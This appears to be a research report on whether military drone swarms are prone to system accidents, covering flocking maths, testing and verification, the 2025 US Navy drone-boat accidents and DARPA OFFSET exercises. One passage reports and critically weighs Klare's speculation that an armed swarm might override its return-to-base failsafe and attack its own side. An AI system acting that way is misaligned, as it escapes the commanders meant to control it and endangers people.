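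Several other European projects offer less evidence of how their drones are coordinated. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a Swedish demonstration video from January 2025 in which ten quadcopters took off in formation and relayed footage to operators on the ground. Drones following a script could look much the same. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. That aim is compatible with either central control or a decentralized group that takes its orders from one person.

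Airbus presented its MARS Autonomy software in Berlin in July 2026. *Bluffant, Airbus a fait voler des drones autonomes capables de "penser" en équipe* (Boero, 2026) reports that the software lets several drones share one artificial intelligence in real time. This could mean that the drones share a picture of the situation, or that one computer directs them all. The Finnish company Patria showed its SWARMR system at a closed event, according to *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland* (Singsit, 2026), published on 3 December. Outsiders therefore had little chance to check how the drones coordinate.

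For China, the evidence is older and mostly about how many drones flew. UNIDIR mentions a 2017 light show in which a private Chinese company flew 1,108 drones, some of which reportedly landed themselves when they fell out of step. A drone can do that by comparing its position with its own script, without taking account of the others. Kallenborn mentions what appeared to be a thousand-drone swarm at a Chinese air show. Neither example shows how a current Chinese military system makes decisions, so neither is a basis for placing such a system on the chart.

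### The argument that no true swarm existed

After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick wrote in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* (August 2025) that they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". They did not count light shows, leader-follower teams or a hundred drones under one operator as true swarming.

They describe a true swarm as a distributed system with no central controller or leader. The drones keep a shared picture of the situation up to date over short-range links and decide together which drone attacks which target, even after jamming has cut them off from headquarters. Better artificial intelligence would not be enough, they argue, because highly intelligent drones would still have to agree on what is happening.

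Bates has a commercial interest in this definition, which makes distributed software the missing ingredient. She founded and runs Cachai, a startup that licenses distributed-systems software for national security, and the article urges the US military to ask for such software in its contracts. Quick also works in distributed systems.

Their warning about labels has nevertheless held up well. K-SWARM's first tests and the Ukrainian cargo system both fall into categories they excluded, and the published account of the Grafenwoehr strike gives no reason to call it a swarm.

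The claim that swarming did not exist is harder to defend. Bates and Quick liken a true swarm to ants and bees, and they say that policymakers who hear the word imagine something like a flock of starlings. But a bird in a flock responds to what it perceives nearby birds doing, as UNIDIR notes, and does not need a shared picture of the whole. The ten drones that Verdoucq and colleagues flew each responded to two neighbours and could pass a disturbance through the group. That is enough to make them a swarm for the purposes of Perrow's chart, whether or not they kept a shared picture. Perdix also counts against the claim if Roper described it accurately, because it was a leaderless group that had made collective decisions in the air almost nine years earlier. Bates and Quick do not discuss it.

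Later evidence from Ukraine weakens the claim further without settling it. The drones that Fink and Westlake describe are linked as well as numerous, so they also count as a swarm under the broader definition. To meet the stricter definition, they would have to keep dividing up the work after losing the ground computer and any one drone. iHLS reported a test in which software reassigned roles after a loss, which covers part of that standard. A fuller trial would involve jamming the link to the operators, removing drones at random and recording whether the rest still divided up the remaining tasks. The result would be better evidence of a distributed swarm than a large number of missions or a neat formation on video.

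## Telling designed collective behaviour from unplanned interaction

Voting and local-rule designs score high on interactive complexity and also produce emergent behaviour, but the two properties are different. Emergence concerns where a behaviour comes from, while interactive complexity concerns whether people expect and understand it. For example, a flock that turns at the edge of a field as its designers intended shows emergent behaviour without surprising anyone.

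### Three cases

Some group behaviour is designed and tested. In *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013), Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew nine quadcopters over a field near Budapest for 20 minutes. When the drones reached a wall of a virtual square 120 metres wide, they turned and set off together in a new direction. No drone was programmed with the group's turn, but the team had chosen the rules to produce it and had simulated them before the flight.

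Designed behaviour can also appear under the wrong conditions. *Swarmbug* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2021) describes one version, a configuration bug, in which settings that work in some scenarios cause a failure in a new one. A swarm that scatters whenever an aircraft approaches, for example, may escape an interceptor but could also send drones across the path of a rescue helicopter.

Sometimes nobody foresees a swarm's collective behaviour. In *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) simulated 37 drones, with a person steering one of them, and unexpectedly found that some drones could break away into isolated clusters.

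Perrow's complexity axis measures unplanned interaction, so designed and tested behaviour adds nothing to a swarm's score. Designed behaviour does add to the score when it appears under the wrong conditions, because people recognise the manoeuvre but did not plan for the trigger. An operator who sees the swarm scatter must work out whether the drones have detected a threat, misread a sensor or received a bad setting. When nobody foresaw the behaviour, the operator has even less information for working out the cause. But if the designers had warned about the triggering condition and a commander flew the swarm anyway, the result was foreseeable and belongs with component failure accidents.

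Emergence should not by itself count as interactive complexity. If it did, no amount of testing could move a swarm on Perrow's chart, whereas Perrow accepted that better organization had moved air traffic control. An assessor should still look for feedback loops, which are on Perrow's list of signs, because they make surprises possible, but a well-tested flock has as many of them as an untested one.

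Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their useful properties. He cites a US Defense Science Board study that found it hard to predict whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission. This is a strong reason not to trust an untested swarm, but it doesn't show that testing is useless.

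### How stable flight turns into oscillation

At each update, the flocking formula given earlier adds three weighted terms to a drone's velocity:

*a* × separation + *b* × alignment + *c* × attraction

In flight, a drone's information about its neighbours' positions is slightly old and slightly wrong, whereas in theory it is current and exact. If a neighbour's true position is *p*(*t*), the drone uses *p*(*t* − *d*) + *e*, where *d* is the delay and *e* is the measurement error.

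Even a short delay can matter. Suppose drones A and B fly in the same direction at 12 and 8 metres per second, and only the alignment rule is active, with *b* set to one half. At every update, each drone measures the difference between their speeds and corrects its own speed by half that difference. The table compares drones that have current measurements with drones whose measurements are one update old.

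| Update | Speeds of A and B, no delay | Speeds of A and B, one update late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 and 8 | 12 and 8 |
| 1 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| 2 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 12 |
| 3 | 10 and 10 | 8 and 12 |
| 4 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| 5 | 10 and 10 | 12 and 8 |
| 6 | 10 and 10 | 12 and 8 |

With the delay and a weight *b* of one half, both drones reach the right speed at update 1 but then correct for a difference that no longer exists. Their speeds keep oscillating in a cycle that repeats every six updates. If *b* is one quarter, the same delayed drones settle down, and by the fifth update their speeds differ by only half a metre per second. A weight of one half causes no such problem without the delay, so the continuing oscillation comes from the combination of the delay and the larger weight.

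A badly chosen weight can also destabilise the pair, even with no delay. If *b* is 1.1, each drone corrects by more than the whole difference, so the faster drone becomes the slower one and the difference grows by a fifth at every update.

Real drones can also oscillate because they cannot change speed instantly. Saffre and colleagues give the example of two drones that hover 100 metres apart and are instructed to be 50 metres apart. Each can accelerate at 10 metres per second squared up to a speed of 10 metres per second. After three seconds they are 50 metres apart, but still flying towards each other at full speed. They need another second to stop, by which time the gap is 40 metres. They then back away and overshoot again, and the gap keeps swinging between 40 and 60 metres. Halving the acceleration widens the swing to between 30 and 70 metres. Two drones could easily avoid this by braking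 early, but Saffre and colleagues consider the calculation almost impossible when dozens of drones push and pull one another.

The alignment rule, which caused the trouble in the first example, is also a common way to reduce this kind of oscillation. It resists differences in speed between drones, much as friction does. Virágh and colleagues simulated ten drones with a one-second communication delay and found that the flock could oscillate without the alignment term, and that strengthening the term made it steadier. But strong alignment also slows the group down, and at extreme settings drones that start from rest can get stuck in place. Random noise sometimes helped in the simulations by keeping hovering drones from oscillating in sync.

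Another remedy is to act on a forecast of the neighbours' movements. A quadcopter has to tilt before it changes direction, so its tilt can help others predict where it will go. In *FDA Flocking*, Jond and Saska (2026) used this information in simulations of ten drones with a delay of 0.4 seconds and noisy measurements. Drones that only reacted to their neighbours did not consistently align, but drones that forecast one second ahead did nearly as well as in ideal conditions. The mathematical analysis also showed that forecasting too far ahead, and giving the forecast too much weight, can destabilise the flock, so the remedy adds two more settings that someone can get wrong.

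### Splitting and collision

A flock splits when the links between its parts disappear. In an early version of the simulation by Saffre and colleagues, drones could end up responding only to others in their own cluster. If each drone responds only to its two nearest neighbours, for example, three drones that are one another's nearest neighbours have nothing to draw them back to the main group. The researchers fixed this by making every drone respond to the leader as well. Clusters still form but usually dissolve. Saffre and colleagues admit they could easily have anticipated the problem, but warn that other emergent effects are subtler.

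Measurement error can bring drones too close together. The satellite receivers that Virágh and colleagues used placed a drone within 2.5 metres of its true position about half the time. If two drones measure a gap of 8 metres, and each is 2.5 metres closer to the other than its receiver indicates, the true gap is 3 metres. Virágh and colleagues chose a push that grows steadily as drones get closer, because with one that grows very steeply at short range, a small measurement error produces a violent swerve.

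In their simulations, drones with a very short communication range could all fly to the same target in the same direction and still collide, because they had too little information about one another. With a somewhat longer range, they avoided collisions but did not form a stable flock.

### Ten real drones near a transition

The clearest outdoor evidence comes from flocking experiments that Verdoucq and colleagues published in December 2025. On 9 and 10 April that year, they flew ten 500-gram quadcopters near Bordeaux in a virtual arena 50 metres across, with gusts of up to 33 kilometres an hour. They kept the attraction setting at 0.5 and raised the alignment setting from 0.025 to 0.4 in steps of 0.025, holding each step for a minute.

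The researchers measured order by polarization. Each drone is represented by an arrow of length one pointing the way it is flying, and polarization is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the number of drones. It is 1 if all the drones fly the same way and averages about 0.28 for ten drones flying in random directions. Polarization was low and unsteady while the drones flew as a loose cluster, and high and steady once they flew as a school. It fluctuated most in the sensitive zone described earlier, between 0.1 and 0.2.

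In another set of flights, the researchers switched the alignment setting back and forth between 0.075 and 0.4. The drones took about 5 seconds to form a school but about 15 seconds to return to a loose cluster, probably because strong alignment forces them to line up, while under weak alignment disorder builds up only as disturbances accumulate. An operator who weakens alignment to break up a school may therefore have to wait about three times as long as one who strengthens it to form one.

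The researchers then flew an eleventh drone at the middle of the swarm as an intruder. With alignment at 0.225, just above the sensitive zone, a head-on approach made the whole group turn. Polarization dropped sharply, and the group recovered within 5 to 6 seconds. In the loose, sensitive and aligned states, the swarm split into upper and lower groups and closed up again about 5 seconds after the intruder left.

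In simulations with 200 repetitions per condition, loose swarms spread out about twice as much as aligned ones but changed their velocity about half as much. Swarms in the sensitive zone were easy to disturb, spreading widely and clearly changing course, but they recovered fastest.

A simple chain model, cruder than the one Verdoucq and colleagues used, helps explain why the sensitive zone has both effects. Suppose that each drone that swerves makes *r* others swerve on average, with *r* below 1. In a large swarm, the total number that swerve is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*). One swerve leads to a total of two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. Neighbours mostly ignore a turning drone in a loose swarm and pull it back into line in a strongly aligned one. A turn is most likely to spread between these extremes, whether an intruder, a gust of wind or a false position reading caused it.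 Verdoucq and colleagues likewise conclude that the sensitivity that speeds up a swarm's response also makes it more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings.

Operators can use the sensitive zone on purpose if they know where it is, but its location depends on the number of drones and differs between simulation and real flight. When the researchers doubled the simulated swarm to 20 drones, it needed about twice the alignment setting to reach the same order. A commander who adds ten drones without changing the software may therefore get a different collective behaviour, one that was designed but is occurring under the wrong conditions.

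The flights are limited evidence. The researchers had few outdoor data for each setting, and one result, at 0.175, did not fit the trend. Each drone had its own controller program, but the commands reached the drones through a ground control centre and changed only twice a second. The experiments therefore tested local rules, but not whether a swarm can operate without a central link.

### Simulation and physical tests

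Simulation lets engineers repeat a flight thousands of times without risking real drones. One run proves little because, as Hälterlein notes, the same scenario can end very differently from a different starting arrangement. Even many runs can miss rare failures. If 100 independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Simulation also misses the effects of anything left out of the model. The simulator that Verdoucq and colleagues used had no wind, communication delay or transmission errors, and it simplified the drones' flight dynamics.

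Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, measured the gap between simulation and reality with five wheeled robots that fetched items in a mock cloakroom. No robot was allowed to enter the area in front of the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. The robots broke the rule in all three settings. On average, a robot was in the forbidden area for 46 seconds in the detailed simulator and 73 seconds in reality. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality.

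Simulation thus revealed the fault but underestimated it, although five real trials are too few to measure the difference precisely. In the simple simulator, the robots also spent more time avoiding one another than searching, lifting or delivering. Avoidance is designed behaviour, but too much of it in a crowded room could lead to livelock, in which the robots keep moving without making progress.

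### Formal verification and the explosion of states

Tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour, according to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018). Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case within a model. In model checking, which is one form of formal verification, a program checks every state that a simplified model can reach for any that break a rule. The cloakroom team's check produced a sequence that put a robot in the forbidden area at the eleventh time step.

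The difficulty is the number of states. A robot that can occupy any square of an 8 × 8 grid and face in four directions has 256 possible states. Three robots together have 256³, about 16.8 million, and ten have 256¹⁰, about 10²⁴. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that earlier researchers could not go beyond three robots on a grid of that size. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which models close to the robots' actual controllers could be checked only for fewer than four robots. Faster computers are of limited help, because each additional robot on such a grid multiplies the number of states by 256.

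Engineers can shrink the problem by treating symmetrical arrangements as one. In some cases they can also find a cut-off, a small swarm that represents the behaviour of swarms of any size. The cloakroom team counted how many robots were doing each of six activities, without tracking individual robots. For ten robots, that reduces about 60 million combinations to 3,003. But the counts can be the same whether two robots are about to collide or are at opposite ends of the room. The team added location data from its simulations, so errors in the simulators could also affect the model.

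Proving that each robot is safe does not show whether the swarm's behaviour is designed or unplanned, either. According to *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), engineers program individual robots but want a particular behaviour from the group, and it is unclear how best to connect proofs about the robots to proofs about the group.

### Automated searches for bad settings

A program can search for settings that cause failures without checking every state. *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* (2021) describes such a search on flight software for single drones. It found 2,036 combinations of settings that made flight unstable without any interaction between drones. The researchers confirmed 106 of them on real drones, which strayed off course or crashed.

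Jung and colleagues built a tool that diagnoses configuration bugs in swarms and proposes, checks and ranks fixes. It compares what a robot did with what it would have done without a particular influence. The tool fixed four bugs in four swarm algorithms, and the researchers confirmed that a fix worked on physical drones.

Even a search that finds bad settings cannot show that it has found them all. *RSFuzz* (2024) identifies the vast number of possible combinations as a main obstacle. The model that Verdoucq and colleagues flew has 21 parameters. Testing every combination of just a low, a middle and a high value for each would take about 10.5 billion simulations, or more than 330 years at one per second. The researchers mapped two parameters and kept the rest fixed.

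The search program must also recognise failures. Collisions are easy to detect, but *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis* warns that common measures such as swarm size and coherence poorly capture how behaviour changes with the surroundings. A flock that stays compact while flying to the wrong valley would appear normal by those measures.

### The AERoS process

Engineers can combine these methods in a single safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for swarms with six stages:

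1. define the swarm, its surroundings and the hazards;
2. write safety requirements for the whole group;
3. decide what data, test environments and measurements to use;
4. design the rules for individual robots and test the resulting group behaviour;
5. verify that behaviour against the safety requirements;
6. put the swarm into its real setting and test it again.

Engineers return to an earlier stage of the process when they find a problem. The main advantage of the process is that it sets limits for the group, whereas the existing robot standards the researchers reviewed cover individual machines. In the sample limits for a cloakroom swarm, collisions at over half a metre per second must number less than one a day when nothing is faulty, and fewer than two when there are faults. Such collisions must rise by less than 0.1 percent when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. Fewer than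 10 percent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time.

Testers can check these limits, and the later cloakroom experiments drew on the same set of requirements. The violation at the fire exit was found because someone had thought to protect the exit. AERoS offers less protection against a hazard that nobody lists. Engineers following it log the differences they expect between testing and real use, but they cannot log differences they do not expect. Abeywickrama and colleagues draw the path from a single robot's failure to a group hazard as a simple chain, but they concede that the real sequence is complex and hard to separate into distinct causes, which is close to Perrow's description of a system accident.

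The process also does not cover robots that change their behaviour through machine learning, and the paper does not work through a complete example. The sample requirements cover faults, crowding and uneven floors, but not an opponent trying to make the swarm fail.

### Klare's warning and the engineers' answer

Michael Klare, an American scholar of peace and security, argues in an essay for the news site Common Dreams that the main danger is that armed drones will communicate without people and jointly choose tactics no commander had considered. They might escalate a war by destroying civilian infrastructure, or communications that also serve nuclear forces. Designers would supposedly program the drones to return to base if they lost contact with their supervisors, but Klare asks whether the "group-mind" might override that instruction and keep fighting, or attack its own side.

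Swarm engineers tend to think they can specify emergence and keep it within bounds. According to Hälterlein, they control the group indirectly by changing the rules each robot follows or the parameters of those rules. They can also express a desired group behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. Saffre and colleagues found it fairly straightforward to produce useful collective behaviour, but added that undesirable emergent properties are just as common.

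The evidence supports Klare's claim about unforeseen behaviour better than his claim that a swarm might override its failsafe. Simulated drones following a few simple rules surprised the people who wrote the rules, so drones that choose their own tactics could well do the same. Klare gives no example of a swarm overriding its failsafe and no mechanism by which it could.

Whether a swarm could leave its permitted area depends on how the failsafe works. If the cut-off described earlier, which ends a flight at a fixed boundary, runs on a separate circuit that takes no messages from other drones, the group cannot disable it, though a false position signal could still cause it to fail. If the boundary is on a map that the drones share and update, one corrupted message could move it for all of them, and they would then leave the permitted area without needing a group mind.

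Much of the engineers' reassuring evidence comes from robots with fixed rules, while Klare is worried about machines that work out their own tactics. Good results from fixed-rule robots are weak evidence of how such machines will behave. A swarm can also obey its limits on position and speed and still concentrate on the wrong building. If nobody foresaw that tactic, it counts towards interactive complexity, even though the limits kept the damage within the assigned area.

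## Examining military trials and accidents

Military trials test larger fleets in rougher conditions than most research flights do, and a few have led to publicly known accidents. To look for interactive complexity in these accidents, an assessor lists everything that failed, identifies which failures somebody had expected, and traces whether the failures interacted in a way nobody had planned. Almost any failure looks foreseeable in hindsight, so the assessor needs evidence from before the accident, such as a documented hazard, a warning or a safeguard. A lock on a switch, for example, suggests that somebody expected people to press it by mistake.

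### The towing accident of 23 June 2025

The US Navy hopes to deploy swarms of autonomous boats, and in June 2025 it was testing some at Channel Islands Harbor in California. The boats were GARCs, 16-foot uncrewed craft built by BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris and Anduril had written rival software to steer them. The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that had less than two months left to deliver thousands of drones.

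Manson gives the fullest public account in *Project Maven*, a book about the Pentagon's efforts to apply AI to war. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), a blog post, reproduces the passage. Support boats were towing the drones out to sea. The drones' engines were in neutral, and as a precaution their autonomy was to stay off until they were well away from the harbour. But an operator on the dock mistakenly sent one drone, which ran L3Harris's software, a message that released the safety lock keeping it out of autonomous mode.

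Once its autonomy came on, the drone had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, although it was still tied to the towboat. It lurched forward, repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of the drone. The towboat capsized and threw him into the water. The drone then turned back and sped towards the towboat. A second captain drove his boat between them, and a third towboat picked up the first captain about three minutes after the drone first moved.

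If the tow line was 15 metres long, the drone could not get 80 metres away from the towboat, as its rule required, because pulling away dragged the towboat along behind it. The software could therefore have kept pulling for as long as it ran. Docks and other boats within 80 metres may also have made the drone turn, which would fit the weaving. The rule does not explain why the drone headed back towards the towboat, and Manson writes that the reason remains unclear.

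The first report, DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, appeared the following week and relied on a Navy spokesperson and anonymous sources. It puts the accident at about 3:28 p.m. and matches Manson's account in outline, but the details differ.

| Question | Navy's statement to DefenseScoop | Manson's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the message do? | Turned the engine on | Released the lock on autonomous mode |
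| Who sent it? | No answer on whether a person or a malfunction was responsible | An operator on the dock, by mistake |
| Why did the drone keep moving? | No explanation | It had to stay 80 metres from everything |
| Who rescued the captain? | Emergency responders | Another towboat |
| What changed afterwards? | A safety stand-down and extra procedures | A physical button to block accidental commands, and a prominent display of the boat's mode |

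The two versions may both be partly true, since releasing the lock could have led to the engine starting. But releasing a lock is different from switching on the function behind it, and Manson writes only that the autonomous mode had "somehow turned on". A Reuters investigation, published in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), may help explain how. In it, an anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed software failures as well as human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company, and defended its software.

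### Whether the towing accident was a system accident

The Navy's version describes a component failure accident, in which one wrong command started the engine of a boat under tow and that boat overturned the one towing it. Anyone planning a tow could foresee this, and the safety lock suggests that someone had foreseen it.

Manson's version adds an interaction between the 80-metre rule and the tow line. The rule would normally prevent collisions, and the line would keep an inactive drone under control in the harbour. Together they turned a false start into a continuous pull. Neither account suggests that anyone had anticipated this combination. Other weaknesses made it worse. A single mistaken message could release the lock, the captain had no control for stopping the drone, and the later change to the display suggests that the drone's mode had been hard to see.

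On that evidence it was a system accident, though a small one and close to the boundary. The strongest objection is that premature activation was a known hazard, and a thorough review of it would probably have asked what the drone would do while tied up. But Perrow's category depends on what people had anticipated, and knowing that the autonomy might come on early is different from knowing how it would behave on a tow line. If a written internal warning about the keep-away rule during towing turned up, the accident would instead count as a known fault that nobody repaired.

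The two boats were tightly coupled, because every movement of the drone pulled on the towboat. Their surroundings had more slack, because two other crews were close enough to improvise a rescue that no designer had planned. The button and the clearer display should make a false start less likely, but neither changes what the keep-away rule does if the autonomy starts while a boat is tied to something.

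The accident does not show emergent swarm behaviour, because only one drone was active, the nearest boats had people aboard, and no drone changed course in response to another. It is relevant to swarms in a narrower way, because drones in a flock also follow a rule to keep apart, and that rule assumes that each drone is free to move away.

### The collision of July 2025

About a month later, two drone boats collided during a Navy test meant to showcase the Pentagon's top autonomous boats. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat by sight as a Saronic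 Corsair and the moving one as a GARC. It describes the GARC hitting a wave, riding up out of the water and over the Corsair's foredeck, and apparently continuing on its course.

On the public evidence, this was a component failure accident. At least two things went wrong. One boat stopped, and the other did not avoid it. Designers could expect both failures, because boats break down and a stationary obstacle is a basic test of any collision avoidance system. The wave may have affected how the GARC struck, but it does not explain why the GARC was heading so close to a drifting boat at high speed.

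That verdict is provisional, because the reports do not establish why the GARC failed to steer clear or whether it was running autonomously or by remote control. Suppose that the stalled boat's software had kept reporting its last speed of 10 metres per second. After ten seconds, other boats' software would have calculated its position as 100 metres from the true one, and a working avoidance program could have steered straight into it. The stall and the stale message would then have combined to cause a system accident, a collision that looked impossible on the screen. No public evidence shows that this happened. The anonymous source in the Reuters report gave the same general explanation for both accidents, which makes it hard to tell their causes apart.

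The collision shows no emergent behaviour either. In a swarm, one boat's stall would have changed how its neighbours moved, but the GARC appears not to have responded to the Corsair at all. Some of the Navy's other problems that summer involved more boats, including a failure of more than a dozen in May, but the number of boats that failed is not evidence of collective behaviour.

### The OFFSET field exercises

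Much richer evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Between 2018 and 2021, two teams took part in its field exercises, most of them in mock towns built for urban combat training. Papers from both teams describe what broke. The equipment is now at least five years old, so the results don't show what current swarms can do.

At the last exercise, in November 2021 at Fort Campbell on the Kentucky–Tennessee border, the team led by Raytheon BBN had hoped for 250 vehicles but had 183: 139 multi-rotor drones and 44 ground robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Northrop Grumman team brought 274: 158 quadcopters, 97 ground robots and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that took off vertically. The team ran up to 174 at once. Both teams used central software to assign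 tasks but let each vehicle navigate on its own, so their designs combined central control with some local interaction.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examines how the Raytheon team's drones got in one another's way. Most of the vehicles were less than half a metre across, but their satellite positioning could be off by as much as 5 metres. A drone that could not find a clear path had to hover and plan again, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

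On 16 November the team set out 91 vehicles and deployed 74. In the first hour, Brown and Adams counted 241 drone blockages of a minute or less, of which 195 lasted under 30 seconds. Very few blockages lasted longer than a minute. If those under 30 seconds averaged 15 seconds and the rest of the 241 averaged 45, together they took up about 83 minutes of flying time, or a little over a minute for each vehicle deployed.

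These blockages were expected interactions. The drones tried to resolve them on their own, and the operator could use a "Nudge" command on any that stayed stuck. The team had also simulated congestion in advance. When Brown and Adams later ran the day's plan through the simulator, it produced an average of 38 new blockages at the start, compared with 31 in the exercise, and it predicted the timing well. Its main error was at one heavily defended building, where the simulated drones crowded together but the exercise's mock defences had disabled the real ones before they could block one another.

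In simulations run before the exercise, drones parked 2 metres apart had fewer blockages than drones parked farther apart, but lost more time to them. Many were stuck near the launch area for so long that they never reached the places where they might have been blocked again. An assessor who ranked the layouts by number of blockages would therefore have chosen the worst spacing. Launching in two or three waves could reduce the congestion, but launching in too many made it worse.

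The Raytheon team's vehicles communicated through a base station, using the same kind of radio network as mobile phones, and lost contact whenever a building or tree stood in the way. The designers expected individual vehicles to drop out, but on 17 November the network itself kept failing for the first hour and a half of a two-hour session (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart every vehicle and the central task software. Gusts reached 28 miles per hour, more than the team had ever flown in, so it planned to try two drones first. The control display also crashed, just after the operator had prepared the command for that test.

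The session plan had called for 118 vehicles. The outage shows how tightly all of them were coupled to one network, but it provides little evidence about interactive complexity. Everyone knew that the vehicles needed the network, and the wind, the outage and the display crash seem to have been separate problems that happened to occur on the same afternoon.

**Overloaded radios.** The Northrop Grumman team ran into a better example of unplanned interaction, in which months of work could be lost even though no radio was broken. The team began with ordinary Wi-Fi, but the concrete buildings created dead zones, so it switched to a mesh network, which worked for small groups. With more than a few tens of vehicles, so many radios tried to transmit at once that data got lost. The radios sent it again, and the extra traffic made the network practically unusable.

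Message traffic grows much faster than the number of vehicles if every vehicle sends a separate copy of each message to every other vehicle. When each vehicle sends one message, 20 vehicles send 20 × 19 = 380 copies, and 200 vehicles send 200 × 199 = 39,800, about 105 times as many, not counting resent messages. The engineers worked with their software supplier but could not make the standard messaging system handle hundreds of vehicles. They replaced it with one in which a vehicle transmits a message once to a whole group, which reduces the 39,800 copies to 200 transmissions.

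Parts that were working properly disrupted one another through a shared channel, which small tests had not revealed. Nobody was hurt, so this was not an accident, but the same kind of interaction could cause one. The episode also supports the earlier advice to count a shared radio channel as a link between every pair of drones.

Taranta and colleagues also describe a "cascade problem", in which a vehicle could not finish its task and either other vehicles had to step in or the commander had to rethink the mission. Most failures came from vehicles misjudging where they were or failing to find a route. This counts as a chain of component failures because handing a task to another vehicle is designed behaviour and the sequence of events is easy to follow. However, the substitutes had similar sensors and could fail for similar reasons.

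A swarm can have many vehicles and still complete little of its mission. The Northrop Grumman team ran 174 vehicles at once, but its ground robots could not steer accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the first of the four mission phases, deployment and reconnaissance. The operator had to mark trees by hand as no-go areas because the map did not include them. Some vehicles still collided with their surroundings, but the paper does not give the number of collisions.

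On 15 November, DARPA surprised both teams by announcing that they would operate in the mock town at the same time. The organisers gave each team half of the site, which limited contact between the swarms. But the teams shared their vehicles' positions, and the Raytheon team's logs mixed the two fleets. Brown and Adams found the fleets difficult to separate in the logs, so they left those sessions out of their analysis.

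### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have involved more capable systems, but the public reports are often announcements of what worked. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Navy used autonomous aircraft to test an information-sharing system called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning. "Successfully" means that the feature did what the Navy wanted, but to place the system on Perrow's chart, an assessor would also need to know how many attempts the Navy made and what happened when an aircraft shared false information.

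The Royal Navy has tried combining drones in the air with drones on the water. Naval Today's *Royal Navy tests drone armada concept* (2026) describes the aim as an armada of both kinds operating alongside traditional ships and aircraft. These machines move at different speeds and detect different things, so they have more ways to interact unexpectedly, but only if they exchange information or share the same space. The US Army demonstration in Germany in November 2026 mixed drones, ground vehicles and existing missile systems. According to Singsit, it was meant to help the army evaluate options for future formations. Such a demonstration can show commanders what they might buy, but it may not reveal how the parts fail together.

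Small research flights, such as those by Verdoucq and colleagues, are still better evidence on this point because the researchers published their settings and even a result that did not fit the trend.

### What secrecy, short trials and selective release do to the evidence

Military secrecy hides the causes of accidents more than the accidents themselves. After the towing accident, the Navy confirmed that a drone had overturned a boat but would not confirm the drone's model. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters on either that accident or the collision, which became public through videos Reuters obtained. Armed forces have good reason to keep some failures secret, since an enemy could exploit them, but the details they withhold are the ones needed to classify an accident. Judged only by the Navy's statement, the towing accident looks like a component failure.

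Later records do not necessarily fill the gap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) covers the towing accident and was created by editors just over a year after it happened. The entry lists only DefenseScoop's report, but it also describes the failed communication between onboard and external software, an explanation that appears in the Reuters investigation and not in DefenseScoop's report. It mentions neither the safety lock nor the 80-metre rule, although Manson's account was already public. Someone searching the database for unplanned interactions would probably overlook this accident.

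Short trials make rare accidents hard to find. The Raytheon team completed 20 sessions at Fort Campbell, but rain moved five to a hotel conference room, where the team used only simulated vehicles. That leaves at most 15 sessions with real vehicles. Even if none of those had included a system accident, the true rate could still be as high as 18 percent per session, at the 95 percent confidence level. This calculation assumes that the sessions were alike, but the weather, the number of vehicles and the plan kept changing.

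Trial conditions may also be too easy. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most commercial firms lack access to test areas with the conditions their products might face in the field. A trial without jamming cannot show how a swarm's rules for lost messages interact with its rules for avoiding collisions.

Selective release biases the public record further. Suppose a programme runs 20 trials, half of which fail, and the public hears about nine successes and one failure. The failure rate appears to be 10 percent when it is really 50. Leaks make failures seem more common, because a video of one boat jumping over another attracts more attention than a hundred uneventful runs. The public record can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

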